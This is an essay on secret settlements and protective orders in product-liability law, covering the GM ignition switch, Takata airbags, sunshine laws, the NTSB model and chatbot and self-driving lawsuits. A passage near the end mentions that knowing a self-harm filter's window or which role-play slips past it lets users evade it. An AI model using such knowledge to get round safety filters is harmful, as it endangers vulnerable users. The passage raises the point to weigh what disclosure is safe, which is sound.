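Megan Garcia and Character.AI could agree to end her lawsuit. The parents of other children who used the same chatbots had no say, although the questions it left unanswered concerned them too. Reformers object to this exclusion, arguing that lawsuits force companies to disclose facts that regulators lack, but that the two parties can then agree to keep those facts secret in exchange for money, without the consent of the people the product endangers next.

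### Facts as a bargaining chip

Regulators depend heavily on what companies report to them. In guidance on protective orders and settlements, NHTSA (2016) complained that manufacturers sometimes fail to report what the law requires or report it late, and that some have to report only deaths. A plaintiff's lawyer, by contrast, can spend years on a single defect, question engineers under oath and go back to the judge when a document is missing. In a 2014 Bloomberg article republished by Carrier Management, the car-safety campaigner Ralph Nader said, "The best information is usually coming out of product-liability suits."

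The plaintiff can then sell her silence. Her injury is in the past, so her silence puts her at little further risk, while the company may face hundreds of similar claims if the evidence gets out. The legal ethicist Richard Zitrin (2014), in *Secret Settlements Fueled GMs Latest Ethical Inferno*, accused defence lawyers of stonewalling discovery and then offering extra money for absolute secrecy, and plaintiffs' lawyers of too often ignoring everyone but their clients.

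Neither side has much reason to object to secrecy in court. Claims Journal (2019) carried a Reuters analysis of the 115 biggest groups of product liability cases in the federal courts over 20 years. In 55 of them, lawyers filed information relevant to public health and safety under seal, and in nearly all of the 55 the plaintiffs' own lawyers did so. Protective orders may have required this, so the figure does not prove that the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted secrecy. But it suggests that if judges wait for one side to object on the public's behalf, usually neither will.

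Secrecy can also make the next lawsuit harder to win. In *Secrecy by Stipulation* (2024), Stanford law professors Nora Freeman Engstrom and David Freeman Engstrom and several colleagues give the example of early lawsuits against cigarette companies. The plaintiffs' lawyers typically worked alone and had little money, and protective orders stopped them from sharing what they found. Each lawyer had to build the case from scratch, while the companies defended themselves against the same allegations again and again.

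Reformers differ on how far the law should go. According to Engstrom and colleagues, most proposals are modest and would keep protective orders, asking only that judges look harder at any that would conceal a hazard. Zitrin, in *The Case Against Secret Settlements* (1999), wanted a flat rule that no agreement may hide information directly affecting public health and safety. He would also forbid plaintiffs' lawyers from accepting protective orders that hide such information.

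In *Secret Settlements and Practice Restrictions Aid Lawyer Cartels and Cause Other Harms*, Dana and Koniak (2003) argue that lawyers' ethics rules and civil and criminal law should prohibit secrecy agreements. They contend that these agreements bring no legitimate benefit that the parties could not get at lower cost in another way. They would also prohibit practice restrictions, which are clauses that limit the cases a plaintiff's lawyer may take in future, by the same means. A practical advantage of rules that bind lawyers is that they can cover private settlements that no judge sees.

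In *A Duty to Disclose Social Injustice Torts*, Gilat Bachar argues that victims of wrongs arising from social injustice owe it to future victims to disclose those wrongs, as an act of solidarity. The legal duty would fall only on victims who sue, and would not cover details that identify them. It would apply when the defendant is a repeat wrongdoer, disproportionately powerful, an organisation or a public body. Bachar criticises existing sunshine laws for covering whatever subject caused the latest scandal. But her main examples are sexual wrongdoing and police misconduct, and it is not obvious that a faulty braking system would count as social injustice. Her duty also burdens the person already injured, although the defendant usually knows more about the cause.

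### The General Motors ignition switch

The reformers' best-documented example is the faulty ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other General Motors (GM) cars. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, which could cause a crash, and the airbags could lose power, so they might not inflate.

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in March 2010 when her Cobalt stalled on a rainy highway in Georgia and crossed into oncoming traffic. Her parents sued GM in a Georgia state court in June 2011. That December, Judge Kathryn Tanksley approved a protective order that both sides had agreed to, according to a 2020 Reuters investigation republished by Claims Journal. The order covered every document that GM marked as confidential in good faith, and kept those documents from NHTSA as well as the public.

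GM then began handing over damning material to the Meltons' lawyer, Lance Cooper. In 2005 a company engineer had suggested a repair that would have cost less than a dollar per car, and GM had rejected it as too costly and not effective enough. Cooper also found evidence that GM had modified the switch between 2005 and 2008 to keep it from slipping, but millions of people were still driving cars with the old switch.

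The Meltons wanted to warn other drivers. Their lawyer, Cooper, worried that if he challenged the order and regulators then decided the switches were not defective, the Meltons' case would suffer. In the meantime, another driver died in a Cobalt in Quebec, with the switch in the "accessory" position between on and off.

GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million in September 2013. Five months later, after its own investigation, it recalled about 600,000 vehicles. Cooper believed that GM had known of the defect for far longer than its recall papers suggested and had recalled too few cars. He deliberately broke the protective order and wrote to NHTSA. The agency, Congress and federal prosecutors opened investigations, which relied heavily on the Melton evidence. GM expanded the recall to about 2.6 million vehicles, and the known toll eventually reached 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The company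 paid NHTSA a $35 million fine and agreed to pay another $900 million to resolve criminal charges that included concealing information from the government.

Kevin Vincent, then NHTSA's chief counsel, told Reuters that confidentiality in the Melton case had "stymied" the agency and that it "could have acted sooner."

It is harder to say how much sooner. Cooper's letter cited evidence he had seen up to a year earlier, whereas NHTSA had been receiving complaints about stalling GM cars since 2003 and about their airbags since 2004. The agency had also examined several fatal Cobalt crashes in which the switch had slipped and disabled the airbags, but it did not make the connection, partly because its investigators misunderstood how the airbag system worked. The crashes behind the toll of 124 began years before Cooper saw any documents. Secrecy may therefore have been one cause among several. The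 explanation from Vincent, a former NHTSA official, also shifts some blame away from the agency.

Reformers reply that the agency missed the pattern because it lacked the kind of evidence the order covered. NHTSA's rules gave carmakers wide freedom to classify incidents, so one switch failure could appear in the agency's records as an engine-cooling problem and another as an electrical one. The connection between the switch and the airbags became public only after the lawsuit revealed what GM knew. Within limits, this is a good answer, because a regulator that has misread its complaints has a greater need for the company's own documents.

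The Melton case was not the first lawsuit over the switch. The campaigning law firm Public Justice, in *The Human Toll of Court Secrecy*, dates the earliest lawsuits to 2005 or before and says that GM quietly settled them. It has not been proven that GM used those settlements to hide the defect. According to The Truth About Cars' *Judge* (2015), Judge Jesse Furman wrote in 2015 that plaintiffs might yet prove an intentional scheme that the confidential settlements "served to facilitate". But he found that the plaintiffs had not shown enough to see GM's communications with its lawyers.

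### Could the regulators have asked?

Victor Schwartz, a lawyer who has defended companies in civil suits, told Reuters that a protective order "cannot block the government", because an agency that hears of a worrying case can subpoena the evidence. Judge Tanksley said similarly of her own order that litigation does not exist to regulate GM and that NHTSA should use its own powers. David Friedman, a former NHTSA official, called this a "catch-22", because an agency will not demand documents it does not know exist. NHTSA made the same point in its 2016 guidance and added that some settlements forbid people from telling the agency anything.

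The case of Yamaha's Rhino, an off-road vehicle that tipped over, gives some support to each side. After his ten-year-old daughter died in a Rhino accident in 2007, John Sand, a house painter, searched court records at a Cincinnati law library. He found more than a dozen lawsuits over similar accidents and sent the details to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission eventually subpoenaed Yamaha, which delivered a hard drive and 62 DVDs of records, including documents under protective orders. A recall of more than 100,000 vehicles followed in March 2009.

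Schwartz is right that the protective orders did not block the commission once it acted. They also had not hidden the complaints, which Sand could read at a library. But more than 40 people had died by the time the commission sent its subpoena, and a federal agency should not have needed a bereaved father to tell it about lawsuits in public files. Public access alone would not have fixed that. An agency would benefit more from a rule requiring that the evidence be sent to it.

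Few courts have adopted such a rule. In the 55 big cases with sealed safety information, Reuters found only three protective orders that expressly let the parties share evidence with regulators. It found no sign in the public filings that any regulator had asked for evidence from the lawsuits.

Even when secrecy keeps evidence from a regulator, it can be impossible to establish whether this affected the regulator's decision. In 2014 two expert witnesses asked a federal judge to unseal documents about Chantix, Pfizer's drug for quitting smoking. She refused two days later without addressing the substance of their request. In 2016 a panel advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had not seen all of the documents, narrowly recommended removing the drug's strongest warning about psychiatric side effects. Pfizer says the FDA and the panel had all the scientific data. One of the experts,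 Thomas Moore, accepts that nobody can know whether the documents would have changed the vote.

### A rifle and an airbag

The Remington case concerns a sealing order. On October 23, 2000, nine-year-old Gus Barber died on a hunting trip in Montana when his mother released the safety on her Remington Model 700 rifle to unload it and the gun fired. She insisted that her finger had not been near the trigger. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve years earlier and 85 miles away, the same model had gone off in a boy's hands and shot his brother, Brent Aleksich, in both legs.

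The Aleksich family had sued Remington in 1991, but the federal court sealed the record and listed the case as "Sealed v. Sealed". The file contained evidence that the company had known of the defect for decades. A judge partly unsealed it in 2012 after a request from Gus's father, Rich Barber. "Had there not been secrecy, Gus might be alive," Barber told the researchers.

He may be right, but an open file would have helped his family only if a journalist, a regulator or another lawyer had read it and spread the warning. Complete sealing is unusual, since outsiders can normally read at least the complaint. Still, it is hard to think of a trade secret that would justify hiding even the names of the parties.

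Takata's airbags show what can happen when cases settle before anyone obtains the evidence. Some inflated so violently that their metal housings burst and sprayed fragments at the people in the car. By November 2014, the defect was known to have killed four people in the United States, and at least ten carmakers had recalled more than 7 million vehicles. The exact cause was still unclear, and NHTSA was investigating whether humidity played a part. Of a dozen lawsuits that Bloomberg reviewed, none had gone to trial, and five had settled before the evidence could come out in court.

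One of those plaintiffs, Kristy Williams, was waiting at a red light in Georgia when her Honda Civic's airbag went off without a collision. According to her complaint, a fragment severed her carotid artery. She sued in May 2010 and settled confidentially the following January. In Florida, a fragment cut open Damian Fernandez's leg, and he settled with Chrysler without suing. His lawyer said it almost seemed that the company meant to "pay us off to shut us up".

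A lawyer in the Melton case had evidence but could not share it, while in several Takata cases no outsider had obtained the evidence. A law that voided Williams's and Fernandez's promises of silence would have let them compare injuries, which might have revealed a pattern sooner, but it would not have given them Takata's test records. Cooper said many of the details about GM's switch came out in depositions, after GM chose to fight rather than settle. The law professor Carl Tobias added that companies are more likely to settle when the defect is clear.

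But confidentiality clauses may have had little to do with hiding the defect. Erik Gordon, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thought the companies might only have wanted to hide the settlement amounts from other plaintiffs' lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety, a watchdog group, accused Honda of leaving at least two fatal airbag accidents out of a NHTSA database meant to reveal such defects. As with GM, reporting to the regulator had also failed.

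### State sunshine laws

After newspapers and plaintiffs' lawyers drew attention to such cases in the 1980s, state legislators introduced 93 proposals between 1990 and 1994 to limit protective orders. Most failed. The two best-known measures that succeeded, in Florida and Texas, date from 1990 and work quite differently.

Florida's statute bars courts from issuing protective orders that conceal a public hazard, or information people could use to protect themselves from one. It defines a public hazard as a product, device, person or procedure, or the condition of one, that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". It also voids any part of a contract that conceals such a hazard or information, but only that part, so a victim who spoke out should be able to keep her settlement money. But she would first have to risk breaking her promise of secrecy, and might have to persuade a judge that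 the danger was a public hazard. A software company could also argue that an update had already removed the danger, so its product was no longer "likely to cause injury".

Florida's statute may apply to two of the settlements over automated systems. Jeremy Banner's family sued Tesla in Florida, and Megan Garcia sued in a federal court there. In 1992 a federal court in Florida held that the statute did not govern protective orders in federal cases, but Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, in *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements*, believe that state laws of this kind generally apply to the settlement contracts. Outsiders cannot tell whether either agreement contains a clause that the statute would void.

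Texas presumes that court records are open under Rule 76a of its civil procedure rules, which the state's supreme court adopted by four votes to three. The rule defines court records broadly enough to include settlements and discovery documents that nobody has filed with the court, if they concern matters with a probable adverse effect on public health or safety. A judge may seal records only after finding that a specific, serious and substantial interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the presumption of openness and any effect on health or safety, and that nothing less restrictive would protect that interest. The Texas rule could in principle have opened the evidence that Cooper held in Georgia, but someone has to bring an unfiled document to the judge's attention, and the parties who have it may want to keep it secret.

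Other measures are narrower. Virginia lets lawyers in injury cases share evidence with lawyers in similar cases despite a protective order, subject to some restrictions. This would have helped the solo lawyers who sued cigarette companies, but not a regulator. Arkansas voids settlements that conceal environmental hazards. In 2002 the federal judges in South Carolina unanimously agreed to stop sealing settlements filed with their court. That rule missed nearly all settlements because parties hardly ever file them, although newspapers had greeted it as a breakthrough.

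Lawyers do not seem to use these laws much. About two decades after Florida passed its act, the state Senate's judiciary committee found that people did not invoke it often and rarely applied it to private settlements. A 2009 review found no published court decision that interpreted or applied the Arkansas law. The laws might have no effect, or some lawyers might obey them by leaving out the forbidden clauses, which would leave nothing to take to court. The Florida review can't show which explanation is right, although Engstrom and colleagues doubt that the act has much effect.

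States have recently resumed passing laws to limit secrecy in litigation, but most of these laws do not cover dangerous products. California's STAND Act and similar laws since 2018 restrict secrecy in cases of sexual harassment and, in some states, discrimination. A 2022 California bill would have created a presumption against court orders that conceal defective products or environmental hazards. It passed the state senate but died in the assembly.

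### The federal bill

Members of Congress have introduced versions of a Sunshine in Litigation Act since about 1990, and none has become law. The first, which was narrow, would have let parties share evidence about public health and safety with regulators despite a protective order. The 2011 version would have stopped federal courts from approving or enforcing settlement terms that restrict disclosure of such information. A 2015 version would have created a presumption against protective orders and sealing in cases relevant to public health or safety, which a party could overcome by showing a specific and substantial need for secrecy that outweighed the public's interest. It would also have stopped courts from enforcing promises not to inform the responsible agencies.

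Business groups opposed the bill throughout, arguing that it would make litigation more expensive for companies that already had to report to regulators. Alfred Cortese, a corporate lobbyist who helped organise the opposition, said the public's right to observe the courts went no further than attending a public trial. Judges also resisted. In 2009 Judge Mark Kravitz told a House subcommittee, on behalf of the federal judiciary's policy-making body, that he wanted evidence of courts granting protective orders without good cause. Reformers could offer scandals but no systematic data. Engstrom and colleagues think the lack of data was a large part of why the campaign stalled, and they have since collected such data from federal dockets.

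Passing the bill might not have helped the Meltons. The 2011 version would have bound only federal courts, and a Georgia state judge had signed their protective order. State law matters more for many injury cases.

NHTSA tried to achieve some of the same result by persuasion. Its 2016 guidance recommends that every protective order and settlement include a clause allowing the parties to give the agency relevant safety information. The consumer commission published a similar recommendation that year. Neither is binding, and Reuters found four years later that they had little effect. Such clauses address the strongest worry about trade secrets, because the documents would go to a regulator and not to competitors. But that also means a rival carmaker would learn only what NHTSA chose to publish or include in a recall. Some commenters had asked the agency to endorse wider sharing, and it declined.

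### Making the defendant pay for research

Sunshine laws can release only what someone has already found out. In *The Knowledge Remedy*, law professor Alexandra Lahav (2020) proposes a remedy for cases in which the necessary research does not exist. She observes that people who sue over a chemical or a product must prove both that it can cause their kind of injury and that it did so in their case. Plaintiffs cannot afford the studies, and the company often has an interest in not doing them or in designing them to find no danger.

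Lahav would let a court order the defendant to pay for independent research into that question. A review in Jotwell describes the order as a new kind of injunction. According to Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, the court would issue it after finding that the company had behaved badly, for instance by preventing or hiding research. Wagner (2022) builds on the idea in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and rigorously investigate the harms they have deliberately stayed ignorant of.

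Lahav and Wagner were mainly concerned with chemicals and medical products, but the remedy would suit automated systems fairly well. A court could order a carmaker to preserve the software version involved in a crash, pay an outside laboratory to test it in the same situation, and publish the results. Publication would matter as much as the funding, since competitors would learn nothing from a study that stayed in the company's files. Of the reformers' proposals, this one comes closest to identifying the technical cause that other developers need to know.

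A settlement usually comes before any finding of misconduct, so a court would have no basis for such an order in most cases that settle confidentially. The parties could still write a study into their agreement, but a bereaved family would probably have to give up some of its compensation to get one. A state attorney general negotiating a consent judgment could insist on a study and give up less.

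## The case for allowing confidential settlements

Defenders of confidential settlements question why the law should push injured and bereaved people to give up part of their compensation in exchange for a published study meant to protect strangers. These defenders include companies and their insurers, federal judges, law professors and some victims' lawyers.

Many defenders of confidential settlements doubt that there is a problem to solve. In a widely cited 1991 article, Arthur Miller, an authority on civil procedure, wrote that claims about court secrecy concealing dangers rested mainly on anecdotes and that statistics were "completely nonexistent". Levine (2019), a Reuters reporter, later quoted the passage to Congress. Miller still held this view in 2006, when he wrote to The Sedona Conference, a legal institute that was drafting guidelines on confidentiality. In the letter, printed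 in the institute's *Selected Public Commentary on The Sedona Guidelines* (2006), he asked whether the guidelines were "a solution in search of a problem".

### What the 2004 study counted

In 2002 the federal judiciary's rules committees asked the Federal Judicial Center to find out how often courts seal settlements. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan, Wheatman and colleagues, 2004) examined 288,846 civil cases that ended in 2001 or 2002. The researchers searched the dockets for the word "seal", read 2,262 dockets in full and checked the papers in 1,410 cases. They found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 cases, or 0.44% of the total.

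Defenders cite that figure as evidence that secrecy is rare. Kravitz (2009), in *Statement of the Honorable Mark R. Kravitz*, used it to oppose that year's Sunshine in Litigation bill. Judge Kravitz spoke for the rules committees, since the Judicial Conference had taken no position on the bill's details. He added that only 503 of the sealed cases had any feature suggesting a public interest, such as a defective product or a death.

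Reformers can cite the same study, which found that the public files almost never contained specific findings to justify the sealing. ABA Journal's *Not keeping a secret* (2004) reported that courts sealed settlements most often when someone had died or suffered a serious disability. However, more than half of those cases came from two plane crashes, and official investigators published long reports on both.

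The study can't resolve the argument because the researchers counted only agreements filed with a court, and parties seldom file them. Federal statistics recorded 22% of civil cases that ended between 1997 and 2001 as dismissed because the parties had settled. That is about fifty times the rate of sealed agreements, and some cases recorded as other kinds of dismissal had probably settled too. Nobody knows how many of those settlements were confidential.

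Reagan and colleagues also concluded that sealing a settlement generally hides only the amount. This is plausible, although they could see important terms in just 18% of the sealed cases. A typical agreement contained a denial of liability, a release from further claims, a sum and a promise of confidentiality. An engineer could not learn from it why a car failed to brake. The promise of confidentiality matters because it stops people from talking, whether or not anyone files the agreement in court.

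### Allegations that nobody has tested

Kravitz's other main point was that the public can read the complaint. A follow-up study of the sealed cases that involved a possible hazard found that the complaints always identified the risk, its source and the harm. Many product liability complaints also named the defective part. On this view, regulators and journalists could already learn about the hazards by reading the complaints.

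Miller objected to sunshine bills because they treated allegations as true and a few documents, taken out of context, as proof of wrongdoing. He wanted the full legal process, including rules of evidence and cross-examination, to finish before anyone decided what to release.

He has a point, and it applies to engineers as well as newspaper readers. The first accounts of the 2026 crash into a Texas house blamed Autopilot. A rival carmaker that believed them might have spent months on its steering software and never looked at how its cars respond when a driver floors the accelerator.

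But the two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if complaints are unreliable, they are a poor substitute for the evidence that a protective order covers. A settlement also ends the process that Miller wanted to finish first, so the public sees the allegations but not the test results and sworn testimony that could have corrected them. When a company settles before anyone sues, as Uber did with Elaine Herzberg's family, there is no complaint either. Crash logs and software versions also differ from a lawyer's allegations in that an engineer can check them, though they can mislead without context.

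### Whose job is it to warn the public?

Miller believes that courts exist only to resolve disputes. He argues that other branches of government are far better equipped to identify dangers and warn people, and that judges who took on that work would have less time for trials. According to Claims Journal's *AAI Continues to Fight Efforts to Ban Confidential Settlement Agreements*, an insurers' association made the same complaint about a California bill, predicting that it would turn the courts into "an information agency".

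Kravitz described why the 2009 bill would have been hard for judges to apply. Before granting a protective order, a judge would have had to find that the material had no bearing on public health or safety, or that the interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing about a hazard. Parties usually ask for the order before they have exchanged any documents. Some cases involve many gigabytes of documents, and a gigabyte holds about 50,000 pages. The judge would have had to search them for evidence of a hazard without help from the lawyers or experts who might recognise it, even in contract disputes that had nothing to do with safety.

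This is a strong argument against making judges screen documents, but a much weaker one against a rule that lets either party send evidence of a danger to a regulator, because no judge would have to read it. Leaving the job to regulators also assumes that they receive the evidence, and in the General Motors case a protective order kept it from NHTSA. Kravitz is right that no one has to share what they have obtained just because there is no protective order, but the Meltons' lawyer wanted to share it.

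Others argue that a settlement is none of the public's business. Grossman (2008), in *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls a secret settlement a contract that the parties have not released to the public, "just like nearly all contracts". But most unpublished contracts leave the parties free to talk about a danger they know of. A confidentiality clause can stop them from warning the people who would most want to know, who did not sign the contract.

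### Victims who want privacy

The privacy argument is more persuasive when it comes from a victim's lawyer than from a company. Allred (2019), in *Assault victims have every right to keep their trauma and their settlements*, says her firm has confidentially settled thousands of sexual assault and harassment claims. Many of her clients do not want their relatives, colleagues or future employers to know what happened to them. Without a private settlement, they would have to file a public lawsuit, testify about the assault and risk a jury disbelieving them, and an appeals court could overturn the verdict even if they won. She argues that they have no duty to give up their privacy for anyone else.

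Someone hurt by a car may feel less need to hide it, but a serious injury claim can still expose their medical history, mental health and marriage. It seems wrong to make people give up that privacy to get compensation.

But Allred's own account suggests a compromise. She rejects the term "hush money" because her clients can still report the crime to the police and testify if subpoenaed. A settlement could likewise leave the cyclist's widow free to talk to NHTSA. Legislators have also protected victims. According to Engstrom and colleagues, all the recent state laws on secrecy in harassment cases protect the victim's identity and let the parties keep the amount secret.

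A ban on confidential settlements would override victims who want silence. New York instead lets an employer include a confidentiality clause in a harassment settlement only if the complainant prefers one. Engstrom and colleagues call this a "phantom" reform because the employer can refuse to pay until the complainant says she prefers it. A law could avoid both problems by letting the victim keep her name and story private while giving the company no right to silence her.

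### Silence as something to sell

A company's wish for secrecy also gives the victim bargaining power. Jeannie Suk Gersen, a Harvard law professor, has written that silence is sometimes the only bargaining chip the weaker party has. Describing the company's position, the defence lawyer Mike Delikat said "there's really no middle ground" between the victim keeping quiet and getting no payment.

Suppose both sides think the widow's claim is worth $2 million. The carmaker also expects that if she talks, it will have to pay another $3 million to people who would not otherwise sue. An open settlement would then cost it $5 million in all, so it gains by paying her anything less than that for a confidential one. If they split the $3 million saving equally, she receives $3.5 million. If a law banned confidentiality clauses, the company might still settle, as defendants in Los Angeles did after California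 restricted secrecy in sex discrimination and harassment cases, but she would lose the extra $1.5 million.

Whether the bargain is fair depends on who would have received the $3 million. If other injured cyclists had good claims, the widow and the carmaker have divided money that the carmaker owed those cyclists. If their claims were baseless, secrecy has saved the carmaker from paying people it never harmed.

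Defenders of confidential settlements tend to stress that disclosure would encourage baseless claims. In a 2002 newspaper article, the law professor Richard Epstein predicted that disclosing settlements would cause a "litigation explosion". But even he expected it to encourage "dubious as well as sound litigation", and sound claims are a cost only to the defendant. Engstrom and colleagues point out that other defenders predict the opposite, that victims who cannot settle privately will not come forward. Each prediction could hold for different kinds of claim, but then neither would describe the overall effect.

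A large published sum probably attracts some weak claims. Courts have not given this worry much weight when an agreement comes before them. In 2002 a federal appeals court wrote that a defendant's wish to avoid looking like "an easy mark" was "not nearly on a par" with protecting national security or trade secrets. Outside court, the parties can keep the sum secret without hiding the danger, and even Zitrin, one of the strongest critics of secret settlements, does not object to that.

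Openness might also discourage the first lawsuit over a defect. The Incidental Economist's *Confidentiality in Drug and Medical Device Litigation* asks why anyone would pay for discovery if later plaintiffs could read the company's records for free. Plaintiffs might all wait for someone else to sue first. This is a real problem when experts are expensive, but in large groups of related cases, courts often partly address it by making the lawyers who benefit from shared work contribute to its cost.

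### Private papers and trade secrets

Discovery forces a company to hand over documents it never meant to publish. Miller argues that a court that uses this power to resolve one dispute should protect the documents from other uses. He treats valuable information as property and notes that its owner cannot make it secret again after it is disclosed. Like Reagan, he thinks companies hand over documents more readily when they can rely on confidentiality.

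Many of the documents in a case concern people who have no part in it, such as customers, patients and colleagues. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Sealing Fate* (2021), a comment by a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, adds that companies now commonly describe the design of their computer systems in discovery, and warns that publishing those descriptions would give hackers and competitors a "roadmap".

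These are good reasons for protective orders, which most reformers would keep. They cannot justify barring the widow from describing what she saw on the road, because her account is not something a court compelled the company to disclose.

Defenders also trust judges to decide what to protect. In 2019 Judge Richard Story told Congress that most trial judges were "very circumspect" about requests for secrecy, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Say They Need Autonomy On Sealing Orders*. Kravitz had cited an older study in which only about 9% of the cases with protective orders were personal injury cases. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026) have since found that judges grant at least 90% of motions to seal, mostly without making the findings the law requires. Nora Freeman Engstrom has cited that research in a request to the rules committee for a national rule on sealing.

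### Chat logs, models and safeguards

The privacy argument is stronger for chatbots than for cars. A car's log records speed, steering and braking. Months of chatbot conversations may record a teenager's sexual feelings, illnesses and family quarrels, along with what he said about siblings and friends who never used the product. If he has died, he can't say what he would have wanted to keep private. His parents may want to publish some passages, as families suing Character.AI did, and keep the rest private. A transcript may also describe a method of suicide that newspapers would leave out for fear of imitation. To show a pattern of failures, the parents' lawyers might also ask for other users' conversations, and those users may not know that the lawsuit exists.

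A rival developer could profit from other material, such as the mix of training data, the hidden instructions that shape the chatbot's replies, or the methods used to adjust the model after its initial training. It could also learn which experiments failed and avoid paying to repeat them. American trade-secret law can protect that kind of knowledge too, so the discovery that a design does not work may be both a commercial secret and the lesson that other developers need. To resolve this conflict, someone would have to decide that a company may keep its successful methods to itself but not the knowledge that one of its designs injures people. Removing the source code from a document would not be enough.

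Describing a safeguard can make it easier to evade. A user who knows how many messages a self-harm filter reads at a time, or which role-play gets past it, can avoid triggering it. Likewise, a driver who knows how a car checks for attention can evade the check. Repairing the fault reduces the danger but may not remove it, because a trick that works on one company's chatbot often works on others. Software security researchers, who face a similar problem, commonly tell the maker first and publish after a repair. If several chatbots might share a weakness, the other developers would need a private warning too.

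These objections mostly apply to complete records. Much of what another developer needs would survive if someone extracted it from them.

| Material | Harm from releasing all of it | What could be released |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Exposes the user, family and friends | The kind of conversation, and when the safeguard should have acted |
| Code and training methods | Lets rivals copy costly work | The version, the conditions of the failure and the general type of fault |
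| Safeguard settings | Helps people evade them | The kind of case the safeguard missed, and whether the repair worked |
| The sum | May attract weak claims | Nothing, because engineers do not need it |

In a hypothetical case, the released account might describe a chatbot whose self-harm filter checked each message separately for three months, so it missed users who revealed their intentions gradually. The company now checks the whole conversation, and in its tests the filter misses 4% of such cases instead of 30%. Nobody could use this account to identify the user who died or rebuild the model, but another developer could use it to test its own filter for the same fault. The account would probably prompt some new claims, mainly from people who had used the chatbot during those three months, but it would also help the company answer claims from people who had not.

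Miller's worry about untested allegations would remain. The company knows its own system best but has reasons to play down the fault, and the plaintiff's expert works for the other side. If the case settles early, the two sides may never have to agree on a cause, so someone with no stake in the claim would need to check the account of the failure before other engineers relied on it.

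## The case for learning outside the courts, as aviation does

In American aviation, a federal agency, the NTSB, does that checking. It investigates airliner crashes whether or not anyone sues, and it publishes the cause even if every bereaved family settles in private. People who take the third position want something similar for automated systems. Settlements could then stay confidential with much less harm to safety, because engineers would no longer depend on lawsuits for information about failures.

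Lawsuits are a slow way to learn, as the Huang family's case against Tesla showed. They also miss most failures, since a lawyer who is paid a share of the winnings needs a serious injury and a defendant with money. When a case goes ahead, each side hires experts to support its own account, and an engineer who speaks frankly about a mistake may lose the case for the company.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that airline passengers trust the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than aircraft makers' advertising. The paper recommends that AI developers share more information about incidents, partly through joint channels. It also acknowledges that aviation's institutions are imperfect, as recent airline crashes show.

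### How the investigators get the facts

An investigation starts with a duty to notify. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to tell the NTSB immediately about any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The duty also covers listed incidents, such as a flight-control failure, a fire in the air or an airliner landing on a taxiway, even if nobody was hurt. The operator must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its internal documents about the event, and file a written report within ten days of an accident. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of the aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years.

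The NTSB has about 400 employees for about 2,000 aviation cases and 500 other transport cases a year, so it borrows expertise. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, to join an investigation as parties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, is a party by law. The parties may send engineers but not lawyers. Each engineer signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, promising that the company will withhold nothing relevant and certifying that they are not there to prepare for litigation. The manufacturer gets early access to the facts it needs to start a repair. A company that breaks the rules can lose its party status, as Tesla did during the Huang investigation after it released information about the crash too early.

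The parties help establish the facts and check the factual reports, which go into a public docket. They can also submit their own view of the cause, which goes into the docket too. But NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and in major cases the Board's members debate the final report at a public meeting.

This arrangement favours manufacturers over victims. According to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, pilots and their families are rarely parties to an investigation and rarely see the evidence before the NTSB has finished. A manufacturer can therefore study the facts of a crash long before the people suing it. The research organisation RAND recommended ways to strengthen the party process in *Safety in the Skies*, but the NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates for much of its technical knowledge.

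The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the regulator. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because the department's own rules and oversight might have contributed to an accident. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes an accident in January 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 over Oregon. The aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts meant to secure the panel. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers adequately, criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for ineffective oversight of Boeing, and made 19 new recommendations. Legal claims for eight minor injuries would probably not have paid for an inquiry on that scale.

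### Keeping the conclusions out of court

If the NTSB's opinion could decide who pays damages, companies would have more reason to be careful about what they told it. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* therefore bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court in Washington state excluded the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

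Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, the bar on using NTSB reports in lawsuits covers only the report containing the Board's conclusions, so lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports. A victim's lawyer can show a jury the measurements but has to find an expert to explain them. Companies take part in investigations even though the facts they give the NTSB could be used against them. One drawback is that both sides may have to wait for investigators to release data or wreckage.

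### From recommendations to orders

On September 4, 2022, a de Havilland Otter seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* traces the crash to a missing lock ring, which had allowed part of the tail's control mechanism to unscrew in flight. The manufacturer has since changed its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the mechanism apart. It also warned operators about an unapproved seal that could make the parts harder to assemble correctly. Anyone who maintains an Otter can read about the cause and the remedy. The NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

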